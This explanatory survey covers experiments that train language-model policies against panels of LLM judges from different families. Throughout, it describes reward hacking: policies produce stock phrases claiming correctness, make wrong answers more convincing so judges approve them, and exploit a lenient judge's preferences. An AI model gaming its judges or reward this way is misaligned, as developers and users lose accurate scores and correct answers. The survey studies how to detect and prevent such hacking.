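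Providers' terms may also rule out some judges. *RewardBench 2* lists some Qwen and Mistral models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and Llama 3.1 models under their own community licence, while outputs from GPT-4o and Claude fall under their providers' terms of use. According to Reuters, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using outputs to build competing models. A judge's score is also an output, so a developer should check those terms before using GPT or Claude as a training judge.

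## What happened when policies were trained against several families at once?

In three experiments from 2026, researchers trained a policy against judges from several families and compared the result with training against one judge. In the first, the policy gave better medical answers than policies trained with any single judge. In the other two, on school mathematics problems, the policy learned to fool the whole panel.

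### A panel that skips disputed answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) took their medical and science prompts and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues and varied only the judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 100 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Some runs used one judge, while others used two judges from different developers to score every answer.

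Their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), changes the plain average in two ways. The first gives more weight to a judge that is sure of its rating. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers read the probability $p_j(k)$ that judge $j$ assigns to each rating $k$. The judge's expected rating and confidence are

$$E_j=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_j(k),\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+\operatorname{Var}_j}$$

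where $\operatorname{Var}_j$ is the variance of those probabilities around $E_j$. The reward is the confidence-weighted average, divided by 5:

$$r=\frac15\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The second change removes disputed answers from the update. If the judges' ratings differ by more than a fraction $\tau$ of the scale's four-point range, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the mean reward of the undisputed answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages it.

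Suppose judge A gives rating 4 a probability of 0.9 and rating 5 a probability of 0.1, while judge B splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their confidences are 0.92 and 0.50. Weighting by confidence gives a reward of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for an unweighted mean. The expected ratings differ by 1.1 points, or 0.275 of the range, so the answer counts if $\tau$ is 0.30 but not if $\tau$ is 0.25.

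GPT-4o-mini graded the trained policies' answers to 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench. GLM-5.3-Flash, whose model family included none of the training judges, later regraded most of those answers.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
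| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.335 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | not reported |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean without disputed answers | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, full RaRE | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Training on the plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's rewards did worse than training on DeepSeek's alone, and slightly worse than the average result from training on each judge separately. Skipping disputed answers raised the HealthBench score by 0.04. Full RaRE had a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.374, above the interval for any judge used alone in the main comparison. Its judge fees were \$4.46 per run, compared with \$18.42 for GPT-4o, a strong single judge.

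On GPQA Diamond, which is scored against an answer key, full RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single-judge policy scored 40.6%. That gap is less than one question on the 99-question test half of the benchmark, and it was not statistically significant across five training seeds. The researchers also tested one checkpoint of each policy with the answer options reordered ten times. RaRE averaged 39.3% and the single-judge policies averaged 36.1% to 38.4%, again without a significant difference.

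### Where did the medical gain come from?

The plain mean and the full method used different pairs of judges because Gemini's interface did not return the probabilities that RaRE needs. Comparing their scores, 0.307 and 0.364, therefore involves a change of judges as well as a change of method. Results for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini alone give a cleaner comparison.

| Source of the reward | Disputed answers | HealthBench |
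|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | kept | 0.339 |
| GPT-4o-mini | skipped | 0.342 |
| Both judges, whole-number ratings | skipped | 0.295 |
| Both judges, confidence-weighted | kept | 0.330 |
| Both judges, confidence-weighted | skipped | 0.364 |

With whole-number ratings, adding DeepSeek's score to the reward made the policy worse (0.295 compared with 0.342). The second judge helped only when the reward used expected ratings, which are much finer and so separate similar answers better. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on one judge's expected ratings, so the finer scale may account for some of the gain. They also did not report results for two judges from the same family or for one judge scoring each answer twice. Without these controls, the experiment cannot show that mixing families caused the improvement.

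Another doubt concerns the threshold $\tau$, which the researchers tuned for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers capped at 1,024 tokens.

| $\tau$ | Share of answers skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Skipping 2% of answers, or about 130 out of 6,400, lowered the score by four points, while skipping 5% raised it by nearly two. The filter itself seems unlikely to explain this. Separate training runs may differ by several points, which is more than RaRE's 2.5-point lead over the best single judge. The HealthBench intervals come from resampling test prompts, so they don't include variation between runs. The DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair had an equally narrow peak, scoring 0.365 at a threshold of 0.30 but 0.235 at 0.25, which is below the starting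 model. The chosen setting held up on the half of the prompts not used for tuning, scoring 0.362, but that was a second test of the same trained policy rather than a new training run.

Cheaper changes to training had effects of a similar size. On the 1,000-prompt subset, a length penalty raised the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone from 0.296 to 0.314, nearly halfway to full RaRE's 0.336. With LoRA, which trains only a small added set of parameters, the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek, and with the filtered Gemini and DeepSeek panel all scored 0.295. The researchers studied only one starting policy, so larger models and other families may respond differently.

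### What the second judge caught

Judging from the logs, a second judge might help by giving low ratings to answers that GPT-4o-mini overrates. In one medical ethics question, the rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the policy's answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. RaRE skipped about a quarter of the 25,600 answers from four two-judge runs, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of the skipped answers.

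The filter therefore served almost entirely to stop GPT-4o-mini from rewarding answers that a stricter judge marked down, the same kind of leniency that Mahmoud and colleagues found in that judge. A strict judge from the same family might have had the same effect. The filter only ignores disputed answers, so the policy was not penalized for the bone marrow answer. Part of each gap between the judges' scores may be a constant difference in strictness. If so, putting the judges on one scale first would change which answers count as disputed.

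Regrading with a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, provides some of the best evidence so far that a policy takes on its judge's preferences. Policies trained with DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen lost between 0.7 and 2.0 points relative to their GPT-4o-mini grades, while those trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o lost 3.1 and 5.1. If GLM-5.3-Flash were only stricter than GPT-4o-mini, every policy would have lost about the same amount. The GPT-4o result is more informative about family bias because that policy was trained against a relative of the original grader, not the grader itself.

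Full RaRE lost only 0.9 points, although GPT-4o-mini was one of its two judges. This is consistent with a judge from another family diluting the first judge's preferences. The other panel doesn't fit this pattern. Its policy lost 2.5 points, more than the policies trained with Gemini or DeepSeek alone, and scored lower than the DeepSeek policy. Each figure comes from a single HealthBench run, so neither result is secure.

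### A panel that collapsed like a single judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested a larger panel and trained for longer. Its method, RLME, gives an evaluator the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and prompts it to judge whether the answer is correct. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes". With Qwen3-4B-Base as both policy and evaluator, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training on the answer key.

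When the researchers kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise, and the solutions turned into stock phrases that claimed to be correct or repeated the final answer. To test whether other models would also reward such solutions, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, and most of the evaluators scored the same empty arguments highly.

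Averaging log-probabilities penalizes a single low score more than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. The panel failed even though any one evaluator could sharply lower the reward by giving "Yes" a very low probability.

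However, the panel was not especially strong. One of its four members was the policy itself, whose judgments changed as it trained. SmolLM3 was another weak point, because accuracy had begun to decline in an earlier, shorter run where it was the only evaluator. All four were small models by current standards.

Giving the judge a few correct answers kept accuracy more stable than adding judges from three more model families. In runs where the policy again judged itself, the researchers put the true answer into the evaluation prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable over the extended run when 10% of prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

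The form of the reward may explain why so few were needed. An evaluator that detects a wrong answer might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001, for a reward of −6.9, while a correct answer with a probability of 0.9 gets −0.1. RLME doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the update keeps the full size of that difference. The penalty works only while some answers in the group are still correct, which was true of most groups before the collapse. The researchers did not combine the panel with true answers, so it is unknown whether mixing families still helps when true answers are part of the reward.

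### Training on a unanimous verdict

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the strictest way to combine judges. In the basic experiment, a single model, Qwen3-4B, answered GSM8K problems and then judged its own answers without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers to exploit.

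Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at 0.20. When exact matches with the answer key replaced the judge's verdicts as the training signal, approval barely changed and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The inflated approval therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

Zhou then gave the answers to judges not used in this training. The table shows how often each judge accepted a wrong answer before and after the training, in the most conservative of three runs.

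| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The Qwen judges' rates rose the most in percentage points, but Gemma's started much higher and had less room to rise. Gemma's rate closed 65% of the gap to 100%, about the same as Qwen3-8B's 60%, while Llama's closed only 17%. Coming from another family therefore did not consistently make a judge resistant to these errors.

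In the next experiment, the policy trained directly on the panel's unanimous verdict. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs, and accuracy did not change. By the end, the panel accepted right answers only six percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 36 points. Qwen3-14B, a held-out judge, accepted 56% of wrong answers at the start and 85% at the end.

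The panel was still somewhat harder to fool than one judge. On the same audit questions, the policy trained on its own verdicts ended with its judge accepting 89% of wrong answers. The held-out result is also weak evidence about unrelated families, because Qwen3-14B is from the same family as both the policy and one of the panel's members. A judge from a fourth family would have been a better test.

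In a repetition with Gemma 3 12B as policy and judge, three of five runs inflated the judge's approval by 16 to 21 percentage points with no gain in accuracy, and the other two did not inflate it at all. Such results can therefore depend heavily on chance. A Qwen judge also accepted errors that the policy learned under the Gemma judge. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in the two inflated runs that Zhou checked with it.

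### Must every voting rule share the blind spot?

Zhou argues that no sensible way of counting votes would have helped. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. Zhou assumes that $q_i$ never falls as $s$ rises and that, for a given $s$, the judges' verdicts are independent. A voting rule $g$ is monotone if changing one judge's vote from reject to accept never changes the panel's decision from accept to reject. Majority, unanimity and any rule that requires a fixed number of accept votes are all monotone.

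If $g$ accepts whenever every judge does, the panel's probability of accepting the wrong answer, $h_g(s)$, never falls as $s$ rises, and

$$h_g(s)\ge\prod_i q_i(s)$$

To prove the first part, we draw a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each judge, who accepts if $U_i\le q_i(s)$. If $s$ rises while the draws stay the same, each judge can only switch from reject to accept, so a monotone rule can only switch that way too. The inequality holds because the right-hand side is the probability that all the judges accept. $h_g$ approaches 1 as every $q_i$ does.

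Requiring a unanimous vote makes a panel less likely to accept an error than requiring a majority, but the risk still rises as the policy makes the error more convincing. Suppose three judges independently accept a moderately plausible error with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The panel accepts it 21% of the time under a unanimous rule and 65% of the time under a majority rule. If the policy makes the error more convincing and the probabilities rise to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the panel accepts it 77% of the time under the unanimous rule and 98% under the majority rule.

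The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one quantity, plausibility, drives every judge's score. If judges instead responded to different features, a policy could raise its score from one judge without raising it from the others, and a rule requiring unanimous approval would block many of its exploits. Some exploits do work on only some judges, including many of the empty-text patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied.

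Zhou's data partly support a shared signal. Before training, the three judges in the table above unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers, compared with about 24% expected if they were independent. After training, they unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with 497 expected if they were independent. Most of these acceptances would therefore have happened with independent judges too, because two of the three had each come to accept over 90% of wrong answers.

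The argument also doesn't cover every rule in use, because some are not monotone. If the rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, raising one judge's score can lower the reward, and under RaRE's filter, a higher rating from one judge can cause an otherwise rewarded answer to be skipped. Both rules still have the central problem, though, because judges that share an error don't disagree about it.

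Finally, the argument gives a direction but no speed, and it assumes that training makes wrong answers more plausible. A policy may find it easier to become correct. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,\text{FPR}-a\,\text{FNR}\le 1-a$$

where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate and FNR is the share of right answers it rejects. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou observed 74. When the policy could reason step by step and began at 84% accuracy on a related test, the gap after training was only 9 points.

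*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied correctness combined with an easier reward such as brevity. It proved that, in a simplified model of GRPO, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either eventually leads the policy to pursue the easier one. This suggests that a policy trained on the plain mean of several judges' scores may drift toward whichever judge is easiest to please, although judges from different families are not the same as correctness and brevity. The paper's remedy gives the easier reward only when the answer satisfies the trusted one. With this remedy, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when it was trained on the sum of the rewards. A panel could use the remedy only if one of its judges was reliable enough to serve as the trusted reward.

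### Solving the problem before judging it

In Zhou's experiments, the remedy was to make the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's and voting. This cut the false-positive rate to 0.012. Telling the judge to work out the problem for itself, and to reject if unsure, still left the rate at 0.719. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the share of problems it gets wrong:

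$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\text{solving accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, so the rate should have been at most about 7%. It was 71.9%, about ten times that, which means the judge was relying on the answer it was shown even when told to solve the problem independently.

Zhou also used the stricter version, in which the judge is not shown the policy's answer, as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, so the reward prevented hacking but did not improve the policy's problem solving. The method also worked when a Qwen judge supervised the Gemma policy, with a false-positive rate of about 0.005.

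One capable judge was enough for this, but the method needs a final answer that a program can match and a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested the method on programming problems by picking the judge's favourite among 16 attempts, then measuring how far the judge's approval exceeded the rate at which programs passed their tests. When the judge committed to a solution first, the excess fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. A medical explanation or a story has no single final answer to commit to, and Zhou leaves such tasks to future work.

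### Other runs with several scorers

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen policies to comment on short stories, and used larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as judges only to evaluate the finished policies. The reward was the mean score from three small ModernBERT models, which the researchers had trained on human ratings of whether feedback addressed the main problem, was specific to the story and offered usable suggestions.

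In a later human evaluation of the finished policies' feedback, the trained models' scores correlated better with the human ratings than the judges' combined verdicts did (0.43 compared with 0.38 for overall quality), which supported using the trained models. The raters also preferred the feedback written after training, giving the Gemma policy's 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the original model's. A policy trained only on the usefulness of its suggestions scored 4.01, so averaging more scores did not produce a better reward here.

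Their evaluation adds to the evidence on family bias. For each policy family, they subtracted the average win rate under the other two families' judges from the win rate under its own. Gemma's win rate was 3.80 percentage points higher under its own judge and Llama's was 2.63 points higher, while Qwen's was 2.78 points lower. The largest effect in the full comparison was between families, with Llama's win rate 5.07 points lower under the Gemma judge than under the other judges. A majority vote among the judges would cancel some of these opposing biases.

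Afrin and Shihab tried the reverse of RaRE's filter in a small pilot. They used DPO to train a policy on examples chosen because two reward models disagreed about them, and compared it with one trained on random examples. The policy trained on disputed examples scored higher with a held-out judge in all three pairs of runs, by 0.023 on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. It therefore remains unclear whether disputed examples are more useful to keep or to discard.

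Evidence from image generation is less directly comparable. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on several rewards delayed reward hacking and made it less severe. With long enough training, reward hacking still became dominant, and the paper recommends stopping early.

### Why do the results differ?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and no run isolates any one of them.

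| | Liu and colleagues | *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | medical questions | school mathematics | school mathematics |
| Judges' guide to a good answer | a rubric for each prompt | none | none |
| Length of training | 100 GRPO steps | far past the point where accuracy levelled off | two rounds of DPO |
| Main measure | rubric scores from a language model | answer key | answer key |
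| Result with the panel | higher score than any single judge | late collapse | more wrong answers accepted, same accuracy |

The rubrics are probably the most important difference. In RaRE's training data, a rubric often states part of the correct answer. One physiology rubric gives both the right option and the mechanism the explanation should mention. If one judge overlooks such an item, a more careful judge can catch the error by reading the same text. The mathematics judges had no such text, so a second judge could easily find the same wrong solution convincing. If so, a panel helps much more when the judges are given the information needed to spot a mistake.

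The length of training matters too. RLME's policies improved greatly before they collapsed, so stopping early would have made the method look successful. RaRE's runs lasted 100 steps, while the policies trained with a single reasoning judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* seem to have needed 700 to 1,000 steps to find the strategies that raised their scores quickly. Steps are not directly comparable between these set-ups, but RaRE may have stopped before its policy found what both judges overrate. Zhou's policy, however, needed only two short rounds to exploit its judge, perhaps because the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers from the start.

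The studies also define success differently. Liu and colleagues tested whether a panel produces a better policy than the best single judge, while the mathematics studies tested whether a panel prevents hacking. A panel could produce a better policy for 100 steps and still fail to prevent hacking. HealthBench also measures much the same qualities as the training rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy's rubric scores can rise while judges who don't see the rubric prefer the original policy. Liu and colleagues did not have judges compare the finished policies' medical answers without a rubric, and they had no human graders. On GPQA Diamond, the only test in their study with an answer key, the panel's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

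## What evidence would show that several families give more robust improvements?

The question is easier to test once "more robust" is split into three claims. Compared with a policy trained some other way, a policy trained by a cross-family panel should show:

- transfer, meaning that judges from families not used in training also score it higher;
- anchor gain, meaning that it does better on a measure that does not come from the panel, such as an answer key or human ratings;
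- durability, meaning that its quality on that anchor starts to fall later, or falls less, as training continues.

A robust improvement meets all three criteria. A policy can easily meet one and fail another. For example, the policies in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* first gained a lot of accuracy and then lost it.

A higher panel score is not evidence for any of these claims, because reward hacking raises it too. Agreement between two judges after training is also inconclusive, because both may make the same error.

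### A check with a second judge

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B policy to act as caregiver to a simulated dementia patient. The reward combined the patient's reactions with scores for whole dialogues from a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B. To test whether the policy had merely learned to produce what Qwen models score highly, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 use the same rubrics to score 2,000 dialogues from the trained policy, ten for each of 200 scenarios.

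The two judges disagreed about safety in only 47 dialogues (Cohen's kappa 0.87). Their scores on the three training rewards had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.91. Song and colleagues conclude that a different training judge would have ranked the dialogues the same way, so the policy is unlikely to be exploiting quirks of the Qwen family.

The check rules out the possibility that Qwen's scores depend mostly on a feature that DeepSeek doesn't reward and that still varies between dialogues, because the correlations would then be much lower. But it can't detect such a feature if training has made it equally strong in every dialogue. For example, if every dialogue used a phrasing that Qwen overrates, all of Qwen's scores would rise by the same amount, which wouldn't change a rank correlation. Scoring the starting policy with both judges would help detect this, because Qwen's average would have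 risen more than DeepSeek's during training.

Both judges also used the same rubrics, so a flawed rubric could mislead them both. Song and colleagues did not train a policy with DeepSeek as the judge, which would have directly tested whether the policy turned out differently.

Other results in the study are better evidence of transfer. The main scores came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose model family was not used in training. It rated caregiving quality at 0.47 for the original Qwen model and 0.82 for the trained policy. Six caregivers and four other experts also compared pairs of responses, and their majority verdict matched the preference implied by Claude's scores on 81.3% of 400 pairs. The improvement is therefore not limited to the Qwen judge's scores. But every RL-trained policy in the comparison was trained with the same Qwen judge, so the study doesn't show whether a panel would have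 done better.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

Song and colleagues' correlations seem to cover all 2,000 dialogues together, whereas their RL method compares dialogues within one scenario. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much this difference can matter. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the gain that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones.

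The overall correlation combines agreement about prompts with agreement about answers:

$$r=\sqrt{B_JB_O}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-B_J)(1-B_O)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $B_J$ and $B_O$ are the shares of the variance in the judge's and the reference scores that lie between prompts. Landesberg measured them at 74% and 81%, so the within-prompt correlation has a weight of only 0.22 and contributes about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. The rest comes from GPT-5's scores reflecting which prompts tend to get good answers, and GRPO discards that information when it subtracts the group's mean.

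The same arithmetic applies to the caregiver dialogues. If 80% of the variance in both judges' scores lay between scenarios, and the judges agreed perfectly on the differences between scenarios, the correlation within scenarios would need to be only 0.50 to produce an overall correlation of 0.90. The actual within-scenario correlation could be much higher, but Song and colleagues do not report it.

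In a follow-up test, Landesberg found that all five judges, drawn from four families, had lower correlations within prompts than overall. The correlations ranged from 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 and 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. A small pilot was closer to RL because it used several answers from one model to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four answers 27.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. Landesberg trained no policy, and 24 prompts are few, but the result is a good reason to measure agreement within prompts and on the trained policy's own answers.

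### The experiment, arm by arm

Replacing one judge with a panel changes several things at once. The panel uses more compute, and its average score has less random noise and fewer ties. It may also include a better judge than the single one. Any of these differences could explain an improvement, so a convincing experiment needs a separate training condition for each.

| Arm | Example | Rival explanation it removes |
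|---|---|---|
| Every judge alone | each judge on either panel | one member produced the gain |
| Best single judge, chosen in advance | the most accurate of these on a calibration set | the panel had a better member |
| One judge sampled repeatedly, at equal cost | several Qwen scores, averaged | more compute, less noise or finer scores |
| Same-family panel of equal size | three different Qwen models | any three models would do |
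| Cross-family panel, matched average accuracy | one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma model | the panel's judges were better on average |

Researchers should choose the best single judge before training because the highest of several final scores is partly luck. If five judges are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs would beat their average by about 1.7 points by chance. In the RaRE experiment, Liu and colleagues compared their panel with the single judge that turned out best, which made the test harder for the panel.

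The repeated-sampling arm needs some randomness in the judge's output, or the judge will give nearly the same score each time. "Equal cost" can mean equal calls, money or computing time, and these may differ a lot. In one RaRE run, GPT-4o-mini's fees were \$0.99 and DeepSeek's were \$3.47, so the combined amount would have paid for four GPT-4o-mini scores per answer. The arm is meant to show how much of a panel's gain comes from less noise and finer scores. It is unlikely to stop reward hacking, since averaging eight verdicts from one judge failed to do so in the debate experiments.

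Experimenters should match the judges' accuracy on calibration answers that are similar in quality and come from the starting policy. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at close decisions. The two panels should also have similar false-positive rates. Otherwise the cross-family panel might win only because it includes a stricter judge, as may have happened with RaRE.

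The comparison should not match the panels on the accuracy of their combined verdicts, because that would remove part of the effect being tested. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 80% if they always err together. If mixing families makes the judges' errors less alike, the resulting gain in accuracy is a benefit of mixing.

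All arms should use the same prompts, rubrics, training settings and rule for combining scores. A method like RaRE, which also skips disputed answers, needs another arm that skips the same number of answers at random.

### Rotating the families

A single held-out judge may share a training judge's preferences, or may have been trained on its outputs. With four families, researchers can train with judges from each set of three, test with the fourth, and average the results over the four rotations. The choice of families matters even in evaluation, where Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families.

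Experiments should also vary the policy's model family. If a Qwen policy improves under a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, the benefit might come from the variety of judges or from having some judges outside the policy's family. Training a Mistral policy against the same panel would help separate these explanations, because none of the judges would be from the policy's family.

Rotation also makes it possible to measure whether a policy has picked up the taste of its judge's family. Let $S_j(\pi_f)$ be judge $j$'s average score for a policy trained by family $f$. For two training families $f$ and $g$ and a held-out judge $h$,

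$$L_f=\left[S_f(\pi_f)-S_f(\pi_g)\right]-\left[S_h(\pi_f)-S_h(\pi_g)\right]$$

The first bracket is the lead that a judge from family $f$ gives to the policy its family trained. Subtracting the lead that the held-out judge gives to the same policy removes the part due to quality, as far as the held-out judge can measure it. This subtraction matters because Awuni and colleagues found that a common measure of family preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers.

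$L_f$ is 4.4 points for the RaRE policies trained by GPT-4o and DeepSeek, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge from the first family and GLM-5.3-Flash as the held-out judge. This figure comes from only one run per policy and one held-out judge.

### What to measure

Held-out judges test transfer, but they can share errors with the training panel, so blind human ratings are a better test of open-ended answers. Raters should see the answers in random order without knowing which policy wrote them, and at least some should work without the training rubric, since the rubric can be the source of the problem. Close comparisons need many ratings. Song and colleagues' raters agreed fairly well when comparing the trained policy with the original Qwen model (a kappa of 0.78), but less well when comparing it with GPT-5.4 (0.43). Even with reliable raters, distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 800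 pairs.

Exact answer keys are more reliable but measure fewer qualities. A medical experiment could score multiple-choice questions against a key and have humans rate longer explanations.

To show that an improvement lasts, researchers need scores from throughout training rather than one final score. At each checkpoint, they can record the anchor score, the panel's score, the held-out judges' scores and the KL divergence from the starting policy. They can then report when the anchor score peaked and how far it had fallen by the end. Since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, they should use half of the test questions to locate the peak and the other half to measure its height.

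Researchers should compare the curves at equal numbers of steps and at equal KL divergence. If the cross-family policy declines 200 steps later but at the same divergence, the panel may only have slowed training, as a lower learning rate might have done. If the policy is better at the same divergence, the panel has probably changed it in a better direction. KL divergence usually grows with answer length, so reporting it per token as well is useful.

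Researchers also need to measure the covariance of the judges' errors on the policy's own answers at each checkpoint, to see whether training makes a mixed panel's errors more alike.

### Why use two different anchors?

Noise in a single anchor looks like an error shared by every judge. Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two anchors. For each of $m$ prompts, take two of the policy's answers. Subtract an anchor's score from the panel's score for each answer, then take the difference between the two results. Call this difference $\Delta^{(1)}$ for one anchor and $\Delta^{(2)}$ for the other. The estimated variance of the panel's error is

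$$\hat v=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}$$

Comparing two answers to one prompt removes any offset that applies to the whole prompt. If $z$ is the panel's error and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the anchors' errors, the expected value of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(z)+\operatorname{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(z,\eta_1)-\operatorname{Cov}(z,\eta_2)$$

When the three errors are uncorrelated, only the variance of the panel's error remains. If the anchors share mistakes with each other, the estimate is too high. If an anchor shares a bias with the panel, such as a preference for long answers, the estimate is too low and hides the shared error that the experiment is meant to detect. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a held-out judge. Two related language models would be a poor choice.

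A held-out model may also be little better than the panel it is supposed to check. On school mathematics problems with at least one correct candidate, two held-out reward models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the panel.

Estimating the variance takes far fewer pairs of answers than guaranteeing a tight upper limit on it. With 80 pairs, Afrin and Shihab's median variance estimate was 0.017, but a guaranteed upper limit required adding a margin of about 0.61. Shrinking that margin to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

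### A matrix of panels

Researchers could test many panels before paying for RL. Afrin and Shihab propose an evaluation matrix for this purpose.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of judges | 1, 2, 4 and so on |
| Source of diversity | different fine-tuning seeds, different pretraining seeds, or different architectures or providers |
| Model that writes the answers | several families |
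| Search pressure | several numbers of candidate answers, plus the starting and final versions of any trained policy |

For every set of judges, the researchers would report error covariance, disagreement, error against an external anchor and the number of judge calls. Larger searches would reuse the candidates from smaller ones, so a change in the result could not come from a fresh sample of answers. Testing many sets of judges also prevents the researchers from generalizing from one lucky pair.

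The matrix was designed for trained reward models. For prompted judges, researchers could use repeated samples from one judge in place of different fine-tuning seeds, and same-family panels could provide some intermediate levels of diversity between repeated samples and judges from different providers. Researchers could then use the matrix to find panels with similar average accuracy but different error correlations, which are the panels most worth comparing in RL.

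### How many training runs?

Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores because of random choices during training. The standard deviation of the final score across such runs, the seed deviation, determines how many runs each arm needs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, the number per arm is

$$n=2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

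where $\sigma$ is the seed deviation. RaRE led the best single judge by 2.5 points on HealthBench and by 0.6 points on GPQA Diamond. With an illustrative seed deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2.5-point effect takes about 6 seeds per arm, and detecting a 0.6-point effect takes 100. The formula assumes a normal distribution, so the smaller experiment would really need another seed or two.

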